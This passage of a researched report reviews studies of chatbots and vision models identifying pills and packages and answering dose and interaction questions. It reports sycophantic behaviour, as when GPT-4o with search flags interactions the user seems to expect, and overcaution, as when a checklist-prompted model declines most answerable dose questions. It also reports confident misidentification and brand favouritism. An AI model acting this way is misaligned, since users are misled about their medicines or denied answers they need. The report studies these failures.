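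Having more look-alikes probably explains part of this drop, but some pills in the larger set also had as few as 61 examples, while each of the three in the smaller set had at least 1,181. Even 32 types is a tiny fraction of the products a person might find in a drawer.

#### Overlapping pills

Chu, Tarroni and Li (2026) ran a related experiment in *Evaluating Few-Shot Pill Recognition Under Visual Domain Shift* to test how well a system can learn new pills from few examples. They trained one model on MEDISEG and another on CURE, an older collection of images of single pills in tidy conditions. They then gave each model one, five or ten labelled examples of five new pill types.

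With one example per pill, the CURE model was 98.9% accurate in the standard evaluation but 13.1% accurate on 133 images of overlapping pills. The MEDISEG model's accuracy fell from 99.4% to 40.6% on the overlapping pills. With ten examples per pill, accuracy on these images rose to 55.8% for CURE and 74.0% for MEDISEG, so training on messy pictures helped.

The size of the fall from 0.989 is doubtful, however, because that figure is an average over the last 500 rounds of fine-tuning, and software normally calculates such averages on the training examples. If it did so here, the model was tested largely on pictures it had just learned from. This would also explain why the score dropped slightly, to 0.977, when the model learned from ten examples per pill instead of one. The comparison between the two models on the overlapping images doesn't have this problem.

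On images of overlapping pills, most errors were pills the models missed. The CURE model missed 82% of pills and the MEDISEG model missed 51%. If the published rates share a denominator, the CURE model named 13% of pills correctly and 5% incorrectly. More than a quarter of the names it gave would then be wrong, although the paper describes wrong names as comparatively rare.

#### Photographs from three hospitals

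*Code-Based Versus AutoML Methods for Pill Recognition in Clinical Settings* (Ashraf, Rádli and colleagues, 2026) tested four pill-recognition models on photographs that pharmacists took at three Hungarian hospitals. One model was the open-source YOLO11, and the other three were built with cloud services from Google, Microsoft and Amazon that require no programming. All four were trained to recognize the same 30 common medicines from 26,880 pictures.

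Each hospital supplied 480 photographs of single pills in the organisers its staff normally used. The researchers kept every photograph, regardless of quality. The table shows the share of pills that each system found and named correctly.

| Test photographs | YOLO11 | Google | Microsoft | Amazon |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same conditions as training | 80.8% | 91.6% | 85.6% | 84.7% |
| Komló hospital | 79.0% | 90.0% | 77.7% | 77.7% |
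| Kaposvár hospital | 80.6% | 71.0% | 62.7% | 70.6% |
| Pécs hospital | 64.6% | 65.4% | 56.0% | 20.6% |
| Laboratory, one pill | 40.0% | 67.5% | 51.7% | 43.3% |
| Laboratory, several pills | 44.1% | 52.8% | 33.6% | 42.0% |

The laboratory pictures had even lighting and a fixed camera, yet on average the systems did no better on them than on photographs from the worst hospital. So even a clean picture has to resemble the ones the system was trained on, and a change of camera or pill box can matter more than clutter. More training data didn't reliably solve this. Google's service scored 79.8% on the Pécs photographs after training on 14,400 images, but 65.4% after training on all 26,880.

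It is harder to tell whether the systems missed pills or named them wrongly. The distinction matters because a missed pill prompts a person to take another photograph, while a wrong name may lead them to swallow the pill. Amazon's service missed 74% of the pills at Pécs, which accounts for most of its failures. But YOLO11 missed only 9% there, and 99% of its identifications were supposedly correct. Those two figures imply an accuracy of about 90%, not 64.6%, so the researchers probably calculated the figures with different confidence settings.

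#### What the lower scores mean for a chatbot

Accuracy measured on tidy pictures may not hold for the photographs people send, so developers need to test the system on pictures from many phones, kitchens and pill organisers. The chance of a mistake also rises with the number of pills in the picture. If a system names each pill correctly 90% of the time and its errors are independent, it will get all six tablets in a compartment right only 53% of the time.

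A pharmacist checking a tray may need to recognise overlapping pills, but a chatbot can easily avoid some of this difficulty by asking the user to spread the pills out and photograph them one at a time. It can also count the pills it found and ask the user whether the number is right.

The larger problem is that these systems choose from a short list. If a model is trained on 30 medicines, its only correct response to any other medicine is to reject it. None of the scores above measure how often a system does that. A general-purpose chatbot has the opposite problem because it could name almost any drug.

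Information about the patient can help separate look-alikes. In *High accurate and explainable multi-pill detection framework*, Nguyen, Pham and colleagues (2023) argued that appearance alone isn't enough, and built a system that also considers which medicines doctors tend to prescribe together and how large the pills are relative to one another. It outperformed standard detectors on 9,426 smartphone pictures of 96 pill types. However, prescription data biases the answer towards the medicine that ought to be there, which is wrong when the pharmacy has dispensed the wrong pill or a spouse's tablet has got into the organiser.

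### Counterfeit pills

The identification methods described so far assume that a pill's markings are genuine. Counterfeiters use pill presses to copy the shape, colour and imprint of real medicines, and a good copy will match both the database record and the reference image. The most dangerous counterfeits contain fentanyl, an opioid that can kill at a dose of two milligrams.

The US Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA) seized more than 47 million counterfeit pills containing fentanyl in 2025 and another 24.8 million in 2026 by early October, according to DEA's *One Pill Can Kill*. At that rate, the 2026 total would be about 33 million. The drop may not mean that fewer pills are in circulation, because seizures also depend on where officers look, and the amount of fentanyl powder seized in 2026 already exceeds the 2025 total.

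DEA laboratories found a potentially lethal dose in 29% of the fentanyl pills they tested in the 2025 fiscal year, down from 76% in 2023, Columbia Gorge News reported. These percentages cover only pills that contained fentanyl, so they don't give the risk from a random loose tablet, but they do show how much the contents of similar-looking pills can vary.

A short calculation shows why a matching photograph is such poor evidence that a pill is genuine:

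odds of genuine after a match = odds before × P(match | genuine) ÷ P(match | counterfeit)

Suppose that 99% of genuine tablets and 90% of counterfeits match the reference image. A match then multiplies the odds that a tablet is genuine by only 1.1, so a tablet bought from a stranger that had a 50% chance of being genuine now has a 52% chance. A better camera or a more accurate model would barely improve this, because the two kinds of pill look the same. Where the tablet came from is far more informative, and DEA's *Counterfeit Pills Fact Sheet* (2026) warns that pills bought outside a licensed pharmacy are dangerous and potentially lethal.

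Poor manufacturing can also be impossible to see. *A critical review on the availability of substandard and falsified medicines online* describes tablets of furosemide, a treatment for fluid retention, bought illegally online. They passed tests of weight, hardness and how they dissolved, but chemical analysis found only 91% of the intended amount of the drug, which was below the permitted limit.

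From a photograph, a chatbot can correctly report only that the tablet has the markings of a particular product. Before discussing doses, it should ask whether the tablet came from a pharmacy. If it didn't, or the user doesn't know, the safe advice is not to take it, even if the markings match perfectly.

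## How well chatbots identify pills and packages

In the best-documented test of a general-purpose chatbot on loose pills, GPT-4 correctly named 22 of 25. Chatbots do better with boxes, where they can read the medicine's name, and they made no identification errors in two small tests published in 2024. Nobody appears to have published an accuracy rate on loose pills for any chatbot released in 2025 or 2026, so the available loose-pill figures cover only older chatbots.

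Most research on recognising medicines concerns specialised systems. *Artificial intelligence for medication recognition and safety*, a systematic review, covers 91 studies, only nine of which combined images with another kind of information. Some of those nine did not involve chatbots; one paired a pill detector with a QR code that encoded the prescription.

### Loose pills

In *Identification of kidney-related medications using AI from self-captured pill images* (2024), Sheikh, Dreesman and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic in Minnesota tested ChatGPT on 25 medicines that kidney specialists often prescribe. For each medicine, they photographed two identical pills side by side on a grey background, one showing the front and the other the back. They used an iPhone 13 Pro Max in good light, held about 15 centimetres away. They told ChatGPT to use its web browser, uploaded the picture and asked,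 "What is this medication?" They counted an answer as correct only if it gave the right name, strength and imprint.

The researchers ran the test on two dates in December 2023 with GPT-4, and on two dates in August 2024 with both an older version of GPT-4 and the newer GPT-4o. ChatGPT scored 22 out of 25 (88%) every time and misread the same three imprints.

| Medicine | Imprint | ChatGPT's reading | Answer in 2023 | Answer in 2024 |
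|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hydrochlorothiazide 50 mg | TEVA 2089 | TEVA 2003 | Hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg | Hydrochlorothiazide 25 mg |
| Nifedipine extended-release 90 mg | NF 06 | NF 05 | Metformin extended-release 500 mg | Nifedipine 5 mg |
| Spironolactone 25 mg | 660 | 550 | Naproxen sodium 550 mg | Diclofenac sodium 550 mg |

The third mistake could lead a patient with kidney disease to throw away a medicine they need. Spironolactone treats heart failure and high blood pressure, while naproxen and diclofenac are painkillers that doctors often tell these patients to avoid.

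In two of the 2024 answers, ChatGPT seems to have taken the strength from the misread imprint, turning "05" into 5 mg and "550" into 550 mg. Diclofenac tablets normally contain 100 mg or less, so checking against a list of real products would have caught the 550 mg error. It wouldn't have caught the hydrochlorothiazide error, because that drug does come in a 25 mg tablet.

ChatGPT identified all three medicines when the researchers typed in the correct imprints, so its errors came from misreading the imprints on the tablets. A user could have corrected these errors by comparing the imprint ChatGPT reported with the one on the tablet. Asking again wouldn't have helped, because ChatGPT misread the characters the same way each time.

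Repeating the test on the same pills also adds little evidence about accuracy on other pills. With only 25 medicines, the true rate under these conditions could plausibly be anywhere from about 70% to 96%. The test was also easier than identifying pills at home, since every photograph was sharp and showed both sides. Poorer pictures would probably lower the score, just as unfamiliar pictures lowered the scores of the specialised systems that Ashraf and colleagues tested on hospital photographs.

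*Improving Management of Acute Kidney Injury Due to Lithium Intoxication*, an undated conference poster by Sheikh, Barreto and colleagues, reports a similar test with 50 pictures from a poison centre's website. ChatGPT-4 correctly identified 23 of 25 lithium products and all 25 pictures of other medicines. It mistook one lithium product for potassium chloride and another for bupropion, an antidepressant. Lithium, which treats bipolar disorder, is toxic at doses not far above normal, and in an overdose either mistake could lead doctors to look for the wrong poison. The pictures were publicly available reference images, so ChatGPT may have encountered some of them in training.

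Developers can also use a chatbot's model for only part of the task. The app in *A Computer Vision Based Pill Recognition Application* uses GPT-4 to read the imprint and a separate model to detect the pill. Its overall accuracy was 90.89%, but this combined score doesn't show how often GPT-4 misread the imprint.

### Packages

In *Assessing the ability of GPT-4o to visually recognize medications*, Bazzari and Bazzari (2024) found that GPT-4o recognised the outer packaging of all 20 medicines they showed it on 6 July 2024. The medicines included tablets, inhalers, an insulin pen and an eye ointment. The researchers took the pictures with a 12-megapixel phone and sent them through WhatsApp first, which compressed them as it would a picture forwarded by a relative. Their prompt said they had been prescribed the medicine and asked what it was, what it was for, how to use it and what side effects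 to look out for.

Five of the packages didn't show the active ingredient, but GPT-4o identified it from the brand name. It also recognised four blurred packages. Two of these are weak evidence that it can identify blurred packages, because the researchers had already shown it clear pictures of the same products. When they later asked for its sources, it listed all the medicines in order, so the earlier pictures were evidently still part of the conversation.

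A package is easier to identify than a loose pill because it has more information than the model needs. A model that misreads one letter of "Augmentin" can still work out the name from the other eight, and the box may repeat the name or list the active ingredient. An imprint lacks this extra information, so a single misread digit can turn it into the code for another medicine. If a model reads each character correctly 98% of the time and its errors are independent, it will read all eight characters of an imprint such as TEVA 2089 correctly only 85% of the time.

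Package design also helps identify medicines. *Clinical Validation of a Handheld Deep Learning Tool* tested a phone app trained to recognise glaucoma medicines. Its text reader found text in only 76% of pictures, while its image model identified 96% of the medicines from their appearance. Combining the two raised accuracy to 99%.

The strength on a box is easier to get wrong than the name, because it is often a single number and the same brand may come in several strengths. A chatbot can also read a box correctly and still misidentify the tablets inside, because someone may have put different tablets in it.

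#### Instructions for using the medicine

Bazzari and Bazzari scored each answer from 1 to 4 for accuracy, precision and clarity, and used the lowest of the three as the overall score. The average overall score was 3.55. Twelve answers received a 4, seven received a 3, and the one about the insulin pen received a 2. Most deductions were for missing steps or missing advice about the particular medicine. The researchers judged none of the answers directly harmful.

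GPT-4o did much worse at drawing instructions for four of the products. The pictures scored an average of 1.5 and included illustrations of someone injecting insulin into the hand and applying nasal gel to the face.

In another 2024 test, ChatGPT correctly identified all 12 medicines from images. Each medicine takes several steps to use, and pharmacists found that ChatGPT's instructions lacked essential details, especially for medicines that are complicated to administer. Software that compared the wording rated the instructions 76% similar to the manufacturers' documents on average, but instructions can score high even if they leave out a sentence the patient needs.

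### Prescription labels and medication histories

Prescription labels also include directions for the individual patient, which a chatbot must copy accurately instead of giving the usual dose. Thetbanthad, Sathanarugsawait and Praneetpolgrang (2025), in *Application of Generative Artificial Intelligence Models for Accurate Prescription Label Identification*, tested two systems on 100 labels from Thai healthcare facilities. One extracted the text with separate software and passed it to Qwen2, a language model from the Chinese company Alibaba. The other used a version of Qwen2 that reads images directly. Both could retrieve records from DrugBank, a drug database.

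The two-stage system was 94% accurate, but six errors in 100 labels would be a lot for someone who relies on the app every day. The single model was faster, but extracting the text first lets the app show the user what it read before it explains anything.

*RxScribe Bench* (2026) is a set of tests built from prescriptions from Indian outpatient clinics. For each medicine, the model has to give the name as written, a corrected name if necessary, and the active ingredient it infers, so evaluators can tell whether it misread the prescription or misunderstood the drug name. The benchmark also scores the medicine list separately, so a model can't make up for wrong medicines by copying non-clinical details correctly.

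#### The smart-glasses test

The most detailed results for a 2025 model come from Menz, Scarfo and colleagues (2026), in *Vision-Enabled AI scribes reduce omissions in clinical conversations*. Ten pharmacists in Australia wore Ray-Ban Meta smart glasses to record 110 mock interviews about patients' medicines, with the packages in view. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro turned each recording into a written medication history. The researchers refined the prompt on 10 recordings and tested the model on the other 100, which covered 372 medicines.

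| Information recorded correctly | Video with sound | Sound only |
|---|---|---|
| Medicine name | 98% | 80% |
| Strength and form | 97% | 28% |
| Dosing directions | 99% | 91% |
| All information, including patient details | 98% | 81% |

The gap was largest for strength and form, which people often leave out when they talk about their medicines. The overall score of 81% for sound alone does not reflect this failure.

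With video, the model made 19 errors in names, strengths and forms. It recorded false information in 16 cases and marked the information as missing in only three. It recorded one 145 mg product as 160 mg, and it replaced dutasteride, a prostate drug, with solifenacin, which treats an overactive bladder. A false entry is harder to catch than a missing one because the list looks complete. The average history covered almost four medicines, and the 19 errors could have affected up to 19 of the 100 patients.

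These results don't measure how accurately a chatbot identifies a medicine from a single photograph. The model could check the package against what the pharmacist and patient said, and the labels were newly printed. Accuracy for medicine names also varied by pharmacist, from 89% to 100%. Menz and colleagues couldn't tell whether the variation came from how the pharmacists spoke, how they showed the packages, or the model itself.

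### Blind and partially sighted users

A blind person may be unable to check a chatbot's reading against the label. *How Multimodal Large Language Models Support Access to Visual Information* (2026) collected 551 diary entries from blind and partially sighted people who used an AI app to describe their surroundings. In 68% of entries, they asked follow-up questions, typically to learn a less obvious detail or have text read out word for word. The initial descriptions of their photographs averaged 2.9 out of 3 for accuracy. The models performed worse in the back-and-forth that complex tasks often need, but participants' trust was still high.

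The app also handled personal information inconsistently. It declined to read names in some participants' letters, but read out medical labels that contained other participants' full names. Withholding names can protect privacy, but a blind person may need the name on a label to avoid taking a partner's medicine.

A chatbot on live video can ask for a better view, but it may not. In *Probing the Gaps in ChatGPT Live Video Chat for Real-World Assistance* (2025), a blind or visually impaired participant held up two seasoning bottles and asked for the ingredients, which weren't on the side facing the camera. ChatGPT answered from general knowledge instead of asking the participant to turn the bottles round. If a chatbot did the same with a medicine box, it could give the drug's usual strength instead of the one printed on the hidden side. Neither study measured how accurately the systems identified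 medicines.

### One tablet and four answers

DHInsights' *One pill, three chatbots, four answers* (2026) describes what happened when Jennifer Bresnick, a health technology journalist, collected a prescription for the antidepressant citalopram 40 mg. She expected brown oblong tablets, but the bottle contained round white ones marked IG on one side and 208 on the other.

She sent ChatGPT a photograph and asked, "What drug is this?" It read the imprint correctly and named the tablet as ibuprofen 800 mg. She then typed the imprint into Google, whose AI summary identified the tablet as citalopram 40 mg. When she told ChatGPT, it replied that Google was wrong and that US citalopram tablets didn't use that imprint.

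Claude first treated the two sides of the pill as different pills. It then suggested atenolol 25 mg, a blood pressure drug, but added that it couldn't tell from the picture. After a second photograph, it suggested ibuprofen 200 mg.

Bresnick's pharmacist checked the tablets and the label, then fetched the stock bottle and showed her the same tablets inside. They were citalopram 40 mg. All the AI tools had advised her to speak to a pharmacist before taking them, and the only consequence was one missed dose.

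ChatGPT had the correct imprint characters but matched them to the wrong drug, which a database lookup could have prevented. In the Mayo Clinic errors, by contrast, it misread the imprints but named the right drugs once it had the correct characters. The tablet's size was also a clue, because an ibuprofen 800 mg tablet contains 20 times as much active ingredient as a citalopram 40 mg tablet and so is usually much larger.

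Bresnick typed the imprint into Google instead of uploading the photograph, which made the task easier, so Google's correct answer doesn't show that it identifies pills better than ChatGPT. ChatGPT's later explanation that it hadn't checked the imprint against an outside source is plausible but unconfirmed.

This is one journalist's report about one tablet, and Bresnick doesn't say which chatbot versions she used. It can't show how often such mistakes happen, especially since few people write articles about correct identifications.

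### False alarms about refills

ChatGPT's answer wrongly suggested that Bresnick's pharmacy had made a mistake. If everyone checked their medicines this way, false alarms like hers could greatly outnumber the misfills that chatbots caught.

Suppose that 1,000 people each photograph a tablet from a newly filled prescription, and that 1.5% of the bottles are misfilled, the estimated rate for all dispensing errors. Suppose also that the chatbot identifies 88% of the pills correctly, as in the Mayo Clinic test, and that each person reports a possible misfill if its answer differs from the label.

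1. There are 15 misfills and 985 correctly filled bottles.
2. The chatbot misidentifies 12% of the 985 correct tablets, which causes about 118 false alarms.
3. It correctly identifies about 13 of the 15 misfills. It gives the wrong name for the other two, but that name probably won't match the label either, so there are about 15 true alarms.
4. Of about 133 alarms, 15 are real, or roughly one in nine.

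At 99% accuracy, there would be about 10 false alarms and still about 15 true ones, so three in five alarms would be real. The general formula is:

share of alarms that are real = m ÷ (m + (1 − m) × (1 − a))

where m is the proportion of bottles that are misfills and a is the chatbot's accuracy. Half of the alarms are real when the chatbot's accuracy is about 98.5%, because its errors are then about as common as the pharmacy's.

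The calculation assumes that the chatbot always gives an answer, that it is equally accurate on right and wrong tablets, and that a wrong answer never happens to match the label. It also assumes that everyone checks their tablets. People are more likely to check when a refill looks different, so the last row of the table assumes that every misfill and 10% of correct refills look different, and that only people who receive those refills send a photograph.

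| Situation | Alarms at 88% accuracy | Share real | Alarms at 99% accuracy | Share real |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Everyone checks, 1.5% misfills | 118 false, 15 true | 11% | 10 false, 15 true | 60% |
| Everyone checks, 0.5% misfills | 119 false, 5 true | 4% | 10 false, 5 true | 33% |
| Only people with different-looking tablets check, 1.5% misfills | 12 false, 15 true | 56% | 1 false, 15 true | 94% |

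The second row may be closer to reality than the first, because not every dispensing error is a misfill. The third row is more encouraging, but it holds only if every misfill looks different from the patient's usual tablets. A patient who receives one small white tablet instead of another may never think to check.

A false alarm does little harm if the person only calls the pharmacy. It is more serious if they stop taking a medicine they need or take something else instead. A call may be worthwhile even when only one alarm in nine is correct, but the chatbot should present the mismatch as something to check, not as proof that the pharmacy made a mistake.

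The opposite error, in which a chatbot reassures someone who has the wrong medicine, may be rarer but is more dangerous. In the Mayo Clinic test, ChatGPT identified the hydrochlorothiazide 50 mg tablet as the 25 mg one. If a pharmacy had put 50 mg tablets in a bottle labelled 25 mg, that answer would have matched the label and hidden the pharmacy's mistake.

Showing the chatbot the label could make such mistakes more likely if the model reports what it expects to see. *6 Fingers, 1 Kidney* (Mayer, Kalinowski and colleagues, 2025) found this kind of bias in medical images by testing 25 models on 100 images of typical anatomy and 100 of rare variants. GPT-5's accuracy fell from 80% on the typical images to 44% on the rare ones, while medical students' fell only from 91% to 83%. When shown a hand with more than five fingers, the models answered "five" 74% of the time. The size of the effect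 may be quite different for pills, but a developer could test for it by photographing the wrong tablets beside a correct label.

A chatbot can use the label more safely by looking up the product and manufacturer it names, retrieving the imprint the tablet should have, and asking the user to compare that imprint with the one on the tablet. A sighted person can make this comparison without relying on the model to read the photograph.

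## How well chatbots answer questions about interactions, doses and stopping a medicine

Chatbots now get most of the drug facts in pharmacists' licensing exams right, but they are much less reliable at applying those facts to a consumer's situation. In a 2025 test, GPT-5 answered 92% of exam-style pharmacy questions correctly. In 2026, the newer GPT-5.6-terra made the right decision on only 55% of consumer-style questions about taking paracetamol or ibuprofen. Some of the most dangerous faults are omissions, which users can't find by checking the facts in the answer.

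### Drug knowledge since 2023

In 2023, pharmacists at Long Island University asked the free version of ChatGPT 39 questions about drugs and judged only 10 answers satisfactory, according to AllSides' *ChatGPT fails to give ‘satisfactory’ reply to nearly 75% of medication-related queries* (2023). The rest were inaccurate or incomplete, or didn't address the question. Fox Business' *Study finds ChatGPT provided inaccurate answers to medication questions* described a dangerous answer in which ChatGPT reported no known interaction between Paxlovid, an antiviral for COVID-19, and verapamil, which lowers blood pressure. Taking the two together can lower blood pressure too much.

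Newer models do much better on tests of drug knowledge. *DrugRAG* (Kazemzadeh, Mokhtari Dizaji and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models on 141 multiple-choice questions from a practice site for the US pharmacist licensing exam. GPT-4o scored 81%, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 87% and GPT-5 scored 92%, but Gemini 3 Pro scored only 75%. The questions are public, so some may have been in the models' training data. They also come with four or five possible answers, unlike consumers' questions.

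Models still tend to invent facts about rarer topics. *A comparative study of the performance of different large language models*, which used the Chinese pharmacist licensing exam, found satisfactory scores overall, but several models made up drug names, doses or side effects when a question was obscure or detailed.

*A Man Asked ChatGPT How to Cut Salt From His Diet* (Illingworth, 2026) recounts the case of a 60-year-old who read on ChatGPT that bromide could replace chloride. He ate sodium bromide instead of table salt for three months, began hallucinating and spent three weeks in hospital. In October 2026, Illingworth informally tested four chatbots with the man's question and five common health questions. None repeated the bromide mistake, and the faults in their answers were now omissions. But the bromide case was widely reported, so chatbots may still make similar mistakes about less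 famous substances.

### Interactions

To answer questions about interactions safely, a chatbot has to recognise dangerous combinations and give the right advice about them. It also has to avoid alarming people about harmless ones, because a frightened person may skip a medicine they need.

For *Large language models management of medications*, Henry, Xu and colleagues tested GPT-4o in the summer of 2025 on 83 lists of three to six medicines. Each list contained either one interaction or none, according to Lexicomp, a professional drug database. GPT-4o had to name the interacting pair or answer "No interaction". The researchers submitted each list five times to the ordinary model, which answered from memory, and five times to a version that could do one web search. On average, 54.7% of the answers from memory were right, compared with 69.2% with search.

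The averages don't reflect a large difference in results between lists with an interaction and lists without one. The table shows how many lists GPT-4o got right all five times.

| Type of list | Number of lists | From memory | With web search |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interaction that needs monitoring | 30 | 7 | 19 |
| Interaction that may need a change of treatment | 23 | 10 | 20 |
| Combination to avoid | 6 | 1 | 4 |
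| No interaction | 24 | 15 | 2 |

With search, GPT-4o found far more of the real interactions but also reported interactions in most of the harmless lists. Henry and colleagues suggest this may be sycophancy, a model's tendency to go along with what the user seems to expect. Another possible reason is that web pages about a pair of drugs tend to discuss possible problems, however minor, and the model wasn't allowed to describe an interaction as trivial.

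Whether search improves the overall score therefore depends on how common interactions are. If p is the share of lists that contain one, the rates in the table give:

- from memory: 0.305p + 0.625(1 − p)
- with search: 0.729p + 0.083(1 − p)

Search and memory produce equal numbers of consistently correct answers when about 56% of lists contain an interaction. In the test, 71% did, so search did better. Search would do worse than memory among consumers who ask mostly about harmless combinations. It could still be safer, because missing a dangerous combination is usually worse than raising a false alarm.

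GPT-4o dates from 2024, and nobody appears to have repeated this experiment on newer models. *RxSafeBench* (2025) tested models on simulated consultations, 1,380 involving interactions and 1,063 involving contraindications (conditions that make a drug unsafe for a particular patient). DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from January 2025, scored 38% on interactions and 59% on contraindications. GPT-4 scored 30% on interactions.

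In tests, more recent models still omit important checks. *Automatic Replication of LLM Mistakes in Medical Conversations* (2025) compares six models, including Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Pro, on many individual clinical tasks. All six failed to deal with the interaction between carbamazepine and contraception. Carbamazepine, an epilepsy drug, can make hormonal contraceptives fail and can also harm a developing baby. Only Claude Opus 4.5 identified the interaction between the antidepressants bupropion and sertraline, and only Gemini 3 Pro checked for the risk of stomach bleeding from anti-inflammatory painkillers. All six did record the patient's drug allergies. The study set out to collect mistakes, so these results don't show how often such mistakes happen in ordinary use.

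Even when a model detects a problem, it may recommend the wrong response. Normand, Borsi and colleagues (2025), in *A Real-World Evaluation of LLM Medication Safety Reviews in NHS Primary Care*, tested an AI system on real clinical data from Britain's National Health Service. It flagged every patient who had a medication problem and correctly cleared 83% of those who didn't. But it identified all the problems and the right interventions for only 47% of patients. That system reviewed medicines for clinicians, and a consumer chatbot usually has less information about the patient, so its warnings about interactions could be more reliable than its advice about what to do.

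### Doses and formulations

The right dose can depend on the formulation. Henry and colleagues asked GPT-4o to list every formulation and strength available in the United States for each of 290 drugs. It gave a complete and correct list for 138 of them (47.6%, although the paper's abstract gives 49%). On average, it left out 1.23 formulations per drug and invented 1.14. The test was strict, since one missing strength of a cream made the whole list wrong. Drugs with more than ten formulations had nearly eight times as many errors as drugs with fewer than five.

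In a third experiment, GPT-4o wrote prescription instructions for 38 drugs, and two pharmacists checked them. Only 25 (65.8%) contained no medication or abbreviation errors. Six had errors in the drug information, several of which came from mixing up formulations. For example, GPT-4o selected the immediate-release version of diltiazem, a heart drug, but wrote instructions to take 60 mg twice a day. That schedule suits the 12-hour extended-release version, while the immediate-release version should be taken four times a day. A person who asks how often to take diltiazem may not know that there are two versions, so the chatbot needs to ask what the label says.

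#### Can I take another dose?

DoseBench is the best test of recent models on consumers' own questions. Kousar, Han and colleagues (2026), in *Can I Take Another Dose?*, collected 230 questions about adult doses of paracetamol and ibuprofen, 145 of them from Reddit and most of the others from existing medical datasets. Two people labelled each question using the dosing rules on US packages. The answer was "yes" for 74 questions and "no" for 114. The other 42 were "ambiguous", usually because the person had left out something essential, such as the time of the last dose.

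One Reddit user asked about taking 2,000 mg of paracetamol twice a day. GPT-4o-mini, a small model from 2024, approved it because the total didn't exceed 4,000 mg a day. But the model didn't apply the single-dose limit of 1,000 mg, which is half of each dose the user asked about.

Kousar and colleagues tested eight models and also tried giving them a checklist of things to consider, a sheet of drug facts, or both. The table shows results for the three OpenAI models.

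| Model and added help | Correct decisions | Prohibited doses approved | Ambiguous questions recognised |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 54.3% | 48.2% | 9.5% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 62.2% | 22.8% | 69.0% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 54.8% | 14.9% | 78.6% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, checklist | 42.6% | 5.3% | 95.2% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, drug facts | 67.0% | 14.9% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5.6-terra, both | 62.2% | 12.3% | 76.2% |

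GPT-4o-mini and the newer GPT-5.6-terra were about equally accurate, but GPT-4o-mini approved more than three times as many prohibited doses. GPT-5.6-terra more often treated clear questions as ambiguous. It correctly answered only 93 of the 188 questions that had a definite answer.

Giving GPT-5.6-terra the drug facts raised that number to 126, but it still approved 17 of the 114 prohibited doses and became worse at noticing missing information. With the checklist, by contrast, GPT-5.4-mini approved no prohibited doses, but it correctly answered only about one in six of the questions that had a definite answer. A developer who measured only false approvals would think this version was perfect, even though many users would get no useful answer from it.

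The false approvals also vary in how dangerous they are. The US label for extra-strength Tylenol, a brand of paracetamol, sets a limit of 3,000 mg a day, while the general maximum for adults is 4,000 mg. A falsely approved dose of 3,500 mg a day would exceed the label's limit but not the general maximum. Kousar and colleagues didn't rate the likely harm, so the 14.9% isn't a rate of severe errors. The models also had to choose one of three answers after a sentence or two of explanation, whereas a chatbot in normal use can ask when the person took the last dose.

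Ordinary software does the arithmetic reliably, but it often fails to extract the facts from people's everyday wording. A simple rule-based program could process only 38 of the 230 questions and got 13 of those right. A promising design, which DoseBench didn't test, would use the model to extract the doses and times, ask the user to confirm them, and leave the calculation to ordinary code.

DoseBench also excludes children, whose dose often depends on their weight and on the concentration of a liquid medicine. A chatbot that scores well on adult tablets may still fail to convert a child's dose from milligrams to millilitres correctly. There seems to be no comparable test of 2025 or 2026 models on children's doses, or on which medicines are safe in pregnancy or with alcohol.

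### Missed doses and stopping

*Performance comparison of large language models for medication counseling* tested five models on questions about HIV medicines. When asked what to do about a missed dose of Biktarvy, a once-daily HIV tablet, ChatGPT advised taking it as soon as possible but didn't mention that this is right only within 18 hours of the usual time. Someone who is later than that should skip the missed tablet and take the next one at the usual time. The paper calls the answer a mild form of hallucination, but it is better described as an omission.

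ChatGPT's Biktarvy answer contained no false statement, but another of its answers wrongly said that people could take ainovirine, also an HIV drug, with or without food. The official instructions require an empty stomach, so a user could catch this mistake by reading the leaflet.

A third error was harder to classify. Doubao, a Chinese chatbot, advised leaving two hours between antacids and the HIV drug rilpivirine. The evaluators marked this wrong and gave four hours as the correct interval. The US label allows antacids at least two hours before rilpivirine or at least four hours after it, so either number is incomplete without the order. The study presents these as typical errors but doesn't show how common each kind is.

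Questions about stopping a medicine have been tested even less, and no published study seems to measure how safely the chatbots of 2025 and 2026 answer them. Yet some users change their medicines after a chatbot conversation. A useful test would include medicines that are dangerous to stop suddenly. Suddenly stopping a beta blocker taken for angina can cause a heart attack, and stopping an epilepsy drug can cause seizures.

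It would also need cases in which continuing is dangerous. If a person's throat starts to swell after a new tablet, the right advice is to call an ambulance and not take another. A chatbot that always replied "Don't stop without speaking to your doctor" would do well on the first group of cases and fail the second. Testing with single questions would still miss harm that builds up over a long chat, such as when a chatbot gradually comes to agree with someone's reasons for stopping the medicine.

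### Brand and generic names

Consumers tend to use brand names, while medical exams mostly use generic ones. In *Language Models are Surprisingly Fragile to Drug Names in Biomedical Benchmarks*, Gallifant, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested whether this difference affects how well models answer questions. Their dataset, RABBITS, consists of questions from two medical exam collections, MedQA and MedMCQA, with generic names replaced by brand names, so that acetaminophen becomes Tylenol. Doctors checked that the questions still made sense.

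Models' scores fell by 1% to 10%, and by 4% on average. Llama-3-70B, an open model from Meta, dropped from 76.6% to 69.7%. The larger models could match brand and generic names with over 97% accuracy when asked directly, but they didn't always apply those matches when answering a question about something else.

Gallifant and colleagues suspect that the models had memorised some of the exam questions. If a model has seen a question with the generic name, changing the name could disrupt its recall of the answer. As evidence, they found that 99% of MedQA's test questions overlapped with Dolma, a large public collection of training text.

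However, only 34% of the MedMCQA questions overlapped with Dolma, and scores fell more on MedMCQA. If memorisation caused the drop, scores should have fallen more on the more heavily memorised questions. A better explanation may be that a model can recognise a memorised question even with one name changed, which hides the weakness. The researchers found that brand names appeared less often in the training text they searched, which could explain the weakness itself.

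No one seems to have published RABBITS results for the models of 2025 and 2026, so it is unclear whether newer models still have this problem. Some related confusions have persisted. Kazemzadeh and colleagues found that models repeatedly confused two allergy medicines, Tavist, which contains clemastine, and Tavist ND, which contains loratadine. The title of a 2025 study of Chinese drugs, *Do "New Snow Tablets" Contain Snow?*, suggests that models may also take traditional names too literally.

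*When AI Recommends a Drug, Marketing May Be Calling the Shots* (Wanjek, 2026) describes a study in which five leading models favoured familiar brands over products with the same active ingredient. In a simulation, following their choices substantially raised the cost of treatment. Recommending only a brand can also lead someone to take the same ingredient twice. Chatbots can reduce this risk by always naming the ingredient beside the brand.

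### Medicines that don't exist

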